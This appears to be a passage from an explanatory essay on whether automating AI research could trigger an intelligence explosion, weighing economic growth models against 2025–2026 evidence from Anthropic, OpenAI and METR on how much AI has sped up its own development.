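Whether a huge AI workforce would help depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally at first, and labour then grows a hundredfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, total research effort rises about thirtyfold. If it is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, no matter how many researchers join. This is the same kind of limit as in Amdahl's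 law.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power can run fewer useful experiments as its models grow.

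A company could test this by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power would slow progress, but think there are ways around this. Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past, so the same computers could run more of them. That is plausible, though it may depend on computing power growing as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that much past progress in algorithms helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, capability would equal training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute,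 raising quality from 5 to 10 would double capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 would add nothing unless compute also increased.

Efficiency also improved while training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If some of that improvement needed the extra compute, estimates of λ/β from those years are too high for a model that holds C constant.

Computing power would probably not stay constant, because an AI company whose products improve can earn more and buy more chips. Higher output would then expand the workforce again, a link that weakened when richer people began to have fewer children, but the added workers would be AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with feedback between different fields of research. In a simple simulation based on trends in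 AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough, but that condition is a large assumption.

Trammell and Korinek review the economics of AI that could do essentially all work. In almost all the models they consider, machines that can build more machines would raise growth dramatically. Machines that do research would speed up this change but might not cause it on their own.

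### Too many researchers at once

In Jones's equation, doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot-making factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find an improvement, build it and test it, usually several times.

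Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the ceiling. In the factory, for example, a good simulator would let engineers test many changes in parallel. He thinks the ceiling rarely mattered in the past because researchers were scarce. It might matter a great deal if their number exploded.

The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

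Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a long way at first, but he points out that it would not necessarily remove it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when extra agents start to duplicate work. Hardly anyone has studied this, so a forecast that relies on a constant λ for enormous workforces extrapolates well beyond the evidence.

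### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made the workforce a little larger. In practice, a company has to finish a new model before it can use it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed to complete the loop once the "generation time", and its length makes a surprisingly large difference.

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and adds the square of its ability in every round. Over five rounds its ability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is explosive by ordinary standards, but its ability stays finite after any number of rounds. If the system instead improved continuously, at a rate equal to the square of its ability, its ability would become infinite by the end of the first round. If each round takes at least some minimum time, ability cannot become infinite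 in a finite period, however much the system gains per round.

It becomes possible only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough, as in the earlier example of chip engineers who run as programs on their latest chip. Even a system that gains the same fixed amount each round would then grow without limit in a finite time.

Rounds can differ a lot in length. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. The shortest rounds change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so according to the paper, their improvements should run out quickly. One possible trajectory in the paper is that growth speeds up while AI takes over the work, settles at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

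Whether this matters in the worked example depends on the starting speed. In the top row of the table, doublings don't get shorter than a month until nearly 14 years have passed. By then efficiency has risen about 70-billionfold, and some other limit would surely have applied long before. But if the AI workforce starts a hundred times larger, the first doubling takes only five weeks, so if training a new model takes three months, the continuous equation is unreliable from the start. Eth and Davidson think efficiency gains could also shorten training. The gains probably could do so for a while, though the newer paper expresses doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

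Progress could still be fast even if there were a minimum generation time. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

The models with L = CA start from the point when AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the partial help that AI gives today could already be enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research (λ/β), the amount by which a more capable AI raises research effort, and the amount by which better software raises capability.

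They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. Based on how scores rise with training compute, each doubling of software efficiency should add about 4.5 points. When λ/β is 1, the loop sustains its acceleration only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

The best available comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers little or no help at the start of this period. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, that estimate means productivity doubled twice over 16 points, or rose about 9 percent per point, so the feedback is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high,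 and because research needs computing power as well as people, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by less than that.

The conclusion depends on λ/β, however. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as in the last row of the table of estimates, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point and 9 percent would be enough. With the estimate of 2.5, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025, and the effect is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

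A value above the threshold may not stay there. If AI can improve only a process that accounts for half the cost of training a model, progress stalls once that process costs almost nothing, and resumes only when AI can improve the other half too. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

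### What greater skill would add

In the model with L = CA, each AI would be no better than a competent researcher even if software became a million times as efficient. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as a labour explosion and something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many extra copies of an AI a gain in its skill is worth. Estimates based on a 2023 study imply that one extra point on the capabilities index is worth the same as having 16 to 35 percent more copies of the same AI. At that rate, the 16 points between the two Claude models would be worth between 11 and 120 times as many copies of the older one. The range is wide, and the estimate combines studies of different tasks and older models.

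More AI labour of either kind raises research effort only to the extent that research depends on labour. If half of a company's research spending went on running AI researchers, an extra point of capability would raise research effort by about 7.5 to 15 percent, and the top of that range just reaches the threshold for λ/β = 1. Even if design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, that is therefore not enough by itself, because experiments may still hold research back.

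Trammell's models of growing workforces leave out the possibility that greater skill helps most with the work that extra copies help least, such as choosing experiments. He thinks future AIs could be made to differ from one another more than human researchers do, which would reduce the problem of shared blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

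An explosion in efficiency might not produce this kind of skill. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even unlimited computing power might not help on problems without such a check. There could then be a huge number of AI researchers that are very good at optimising code, while people remain better at judging which new ideas deserve years of work.

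## What happened as AI took over programming work

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over most of the programming at some of the companies that build them, while people continued to choose the research problems. This was the first real, though partial, test of the arguments about parity. If programming had been the main bottleneck in AI research, progress should have sped up a great deal once machines could program quickly.

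We can't tell whether this happened from the amount of code AI writes. A company could produce ten times as much code and improve its models no faster, because the extra code was unimportant or experiments took as long as before. Faster improvement in the models, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff, would be better evidence. But a single increase in pace would show only that AI helps, while an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising as developers put each new model to work.

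### How much of the work AI does

In 1951, Good thought a machine would probably overtake people intellectually once it could do its own programming. Anthropic's Claude models now do most of their own programming. Anthropic attributed more than 80 percent of the lines of code it merged into its codebase in May 2026 to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also cited figures of 90 percent or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

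By September, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to the prospectus the company filed before going public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't give the proportion of Claude's code that goes into use without human edits. Anthropic also warns investors that no outside party has verified several of its operating figures.

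The volume of code engineers produce can be a poor measure of their productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. For the following quarter, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 volume. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but the engineers are unlikely to have become five times as productive in one quarter.

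Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's part in research as a whole. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from the work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and grouped them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of work from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

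By August, Claude "led" (AL4) about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent. No category reached AL5. Claude models supplied the ratings, so an error in how Claude rates its own contribution would affect the whole index. The share that Claude led may also include very few of the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

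OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent spends eight hours on a task a person could do in one, that still counts as a full workday.

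The agents also often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

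Both companies have reasons to want impressive figures. Anthropic's statistics help advertise the programming agent it sells, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using each Claude to build the next. But Anthropic might prefer to report that AI speeds up its progress by slightly less than a factor of two. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company plans to have costly protections against theft and misbehaviour in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

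### More code and more finished work

In 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

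Those tools are now long out of date. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because a fair comparison had become hard to arrange: many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they expected it to help with.

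The first trial still matters because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work. Looking back, they estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, compared with 2 times for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026, but the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

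AI has increased programmers' output more than it has sped up progress, partly because some of the extra work would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the fixes improved the software without saving Anthropic that much work. Staff also use Claude to build exploratory tools that they would otherwise have gone without.

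More code can also create delays later in the process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest. The company responded by having Claude review every proposed change as well. Its tests on old code showed that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, so people still have to find the rest.

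### Choosing what to try

AI does best when somebody else has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, so the models have clearly overtaken people at this kind of task. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so real training runs will not get 52 times cheaper.

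Agents can also design experiments to solve a problem that people have set. In another Anthropic project, the problem was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 percent, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But scoring well on a given test is only part of a researcher's work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

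Another test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed the models everything up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. The comparison favoured the models because it used only moments when the humans had made mistakes. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

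Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models might do better. But the agents failed roughly where Anthropic's own staff think people still have an advantage, in deciding which questions matter and which results to trust.

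OpenAI's usage records are consistent with this, since high-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what its agents write. That isn't strong evidence on its own, because people also use few words to plan.

Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much. In its view, ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this kind of work. The argument is partly convincing, since the doubling of pace described below would be hard to explain if only big ideas mattered. However, even routine progress depends on choosing well among hundreds of possible experiments when there is only enough computing power for some of them. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, which makes choosing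 well more important.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The next month, in the system card (a technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that a private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

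METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a direct measurement of how much AI progress has sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

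The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
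|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, July to September 2026 | over 45 times | 2024 |
| Code per engineer, April to June 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity, late 2026 | about 12 times | working without AI |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity, March 2026 | about 4 times | working without AI |
| Pace of model improvement, year to October 2026 | about 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

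The measures closest to the final product rose the least. The same pattern appeared in the software releases and downloads that Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted.

#### The steady public index

Epoch AI's own index, which covers models from every company, shows a much smaller change. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 a year since 2024. Judging by this index alone, AI took over most of the programming at a leading company without much effect on the speed of progress.

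One of several possible explanations is Todd's guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic's index includes more programming and other work by agents, whereas the top end of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. If so, progress may have sped up mainly in the skills that AI companies use themselves. Todd thinks those skills matter more for starting a feedback loop, which seems right, but then the doubling at Anthropic shouldn't be read as a doubling in general intelligence.

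The estimated speedup also depends on unreleased models, rising from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the newest internal models were added. METR had scores for three unreleased models that were better than those of any model Anthropic had released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the results from public models alone could instead fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate.

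When METR included models from all developers, it got a speedup of only 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. And as with chess ratings, equal steps on the index may not correspond to equal amounts of progress.

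#### How much of it was due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring doesn't look like a good explanation either. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, or about 2.7 times a year, but the leading laboratories had been growing two- to threefold a year already. (These are employees of every kind, so research staff may have grown at a different rate.)

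METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If this means 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had not used AI. The gain from AI came mostly from people working with it. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

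Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the removal. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

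METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team. METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's own statistics, but much less than a study whose evidence other researchers could examine. A real acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but its size and causes remain quite uncertain.

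### How strong the feedback is

A doubling in the pace of progress may require a much larger gain in the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. AI capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose they used to contribute equally. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
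2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary gain may be about ten times.

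This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the employees' figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and people have overestimated this kind of gain before. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for 70 percent of research instead of half, labour would need to rise only 2.7 to 4.8 times.

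If Cotra is roughly right, though, a shortage of experiments cannot be as severe a limit as some economists feared. With the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, as in the earlier example, an unlimited workforce can at most double research effort, which would barely reach the bottom of Cotra's range for algorithms. So either labour can replace experiments more easily than the example assumes, or AI has also helped researchers get more out of each experiment.

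Ramez Naam, who used Intel as an example of a self-improving organisation in 2010, returned to the question in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He argued that the feedback from AI to AI research was several times too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. He also interpreted the results of OpenAI's models as showing no improvement on real research tasks, despite large gains elsewhere.

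The latest staff estimates allow a rough check against Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a rise in research effort of about 15 percent per index point when λ/β is 1. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain in March 2026 and a twelvefold gain that autumn, so their estimated productivity tripled. That is a rise of about 15 percent per point if the models improved by 8 points in that time, or about 8 percent per point if they improved by 15.

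However, this covers only labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, total research effort rose by about 4 to 7 percent per point, a quarter to half of the threshold, which supports Naam. But if λ/β is about 2, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the threshold falls to around 7 percent, and the top of the range just reaches it. The staff estimates could also easily be wrong by enough to change the answer.

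The natural reply to Naam is that the feedback is getting stronger. The same comparison for the period since early 2025 gave an average of 9 percent per point for labour, and most of the new range is above that. METR, reporting two months after Naam's article, saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It also found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and says it isn't confident in its current view.

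Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. These projections assume that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. Tests of research judgement give some reason to doubt this.

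METR's main result doesn't show whether the acceleration compounds. It compares the average rate for the year after October 2025 with the average rate for the period before, so progress could have jumped to a faster rate and stayed there, or it could have been speeding up all year. Cotra's third step could reconcile a steady pace with the rising staff estimates, since AI would have to help more and more just to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, feedback would be strong enough to keep progress fast but not to make it explosive. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models may reflect continuing acceleration, but with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, it could also be noise.

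### What this implies about parity

Anthropic's experience suggests that AI can speed up AI research before it matches a researcher at the whole job. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and complained that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Those models still depended on people to set their goals and judge their results.

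This evidence also counts against the simplest version of the "one more programmer" objection. Claude would be one more programmer if Anthropic could run only a single copy at human speed. But the company uses so much of it that, at customer prices, its monthly internal use has been worth more than its monthly spending on staff, excluding payments in shares, since April 2026. Each engineer can direct several agents at once. Cheap labour in large amounts seems to have mattered, which is consistent with the growth models, but Claude also became much more skilled over the same period, and nobody has separated the two effects.

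AI matched programmers without causing an intelligence explosion, and the gain was smaller than some forecasters expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make AI software progress about five times as fast. With Claude writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, Cotra put the speedup in algorithmic progress at only two to three times. This doesn't refute their guess, because Claude may not meet their definition of a superhuman coder, which requires enormous advantages in speed and numbers. Still, much of what limits AI research evidently lies outside programming.

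An objector could therefore argue that events so far resemble the human record, since people have used a powerful new tool to make better tools, and progress has sped up without a takeoff. Someone who believes parity is enough can answer that humans are still in the loop, as they were at Intel. People choose most of the experiments and decide which results to believe, and the index found no work that Claude did entirely alone. Both descriptions fit the evidence because full parity hasn't been tested yet.

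Such a test would need an AI that could take an open research question, choose its own experiments and produce results that experts accept, at least as often as a competent researcher with the same computing power. A larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' study could show whether an AI had reached that point. We would then need to measure how the pace of progress changed when thousands of copies did the same work. The companies already have much of the necessary data, and METR researchers have published a list of what they would like released.
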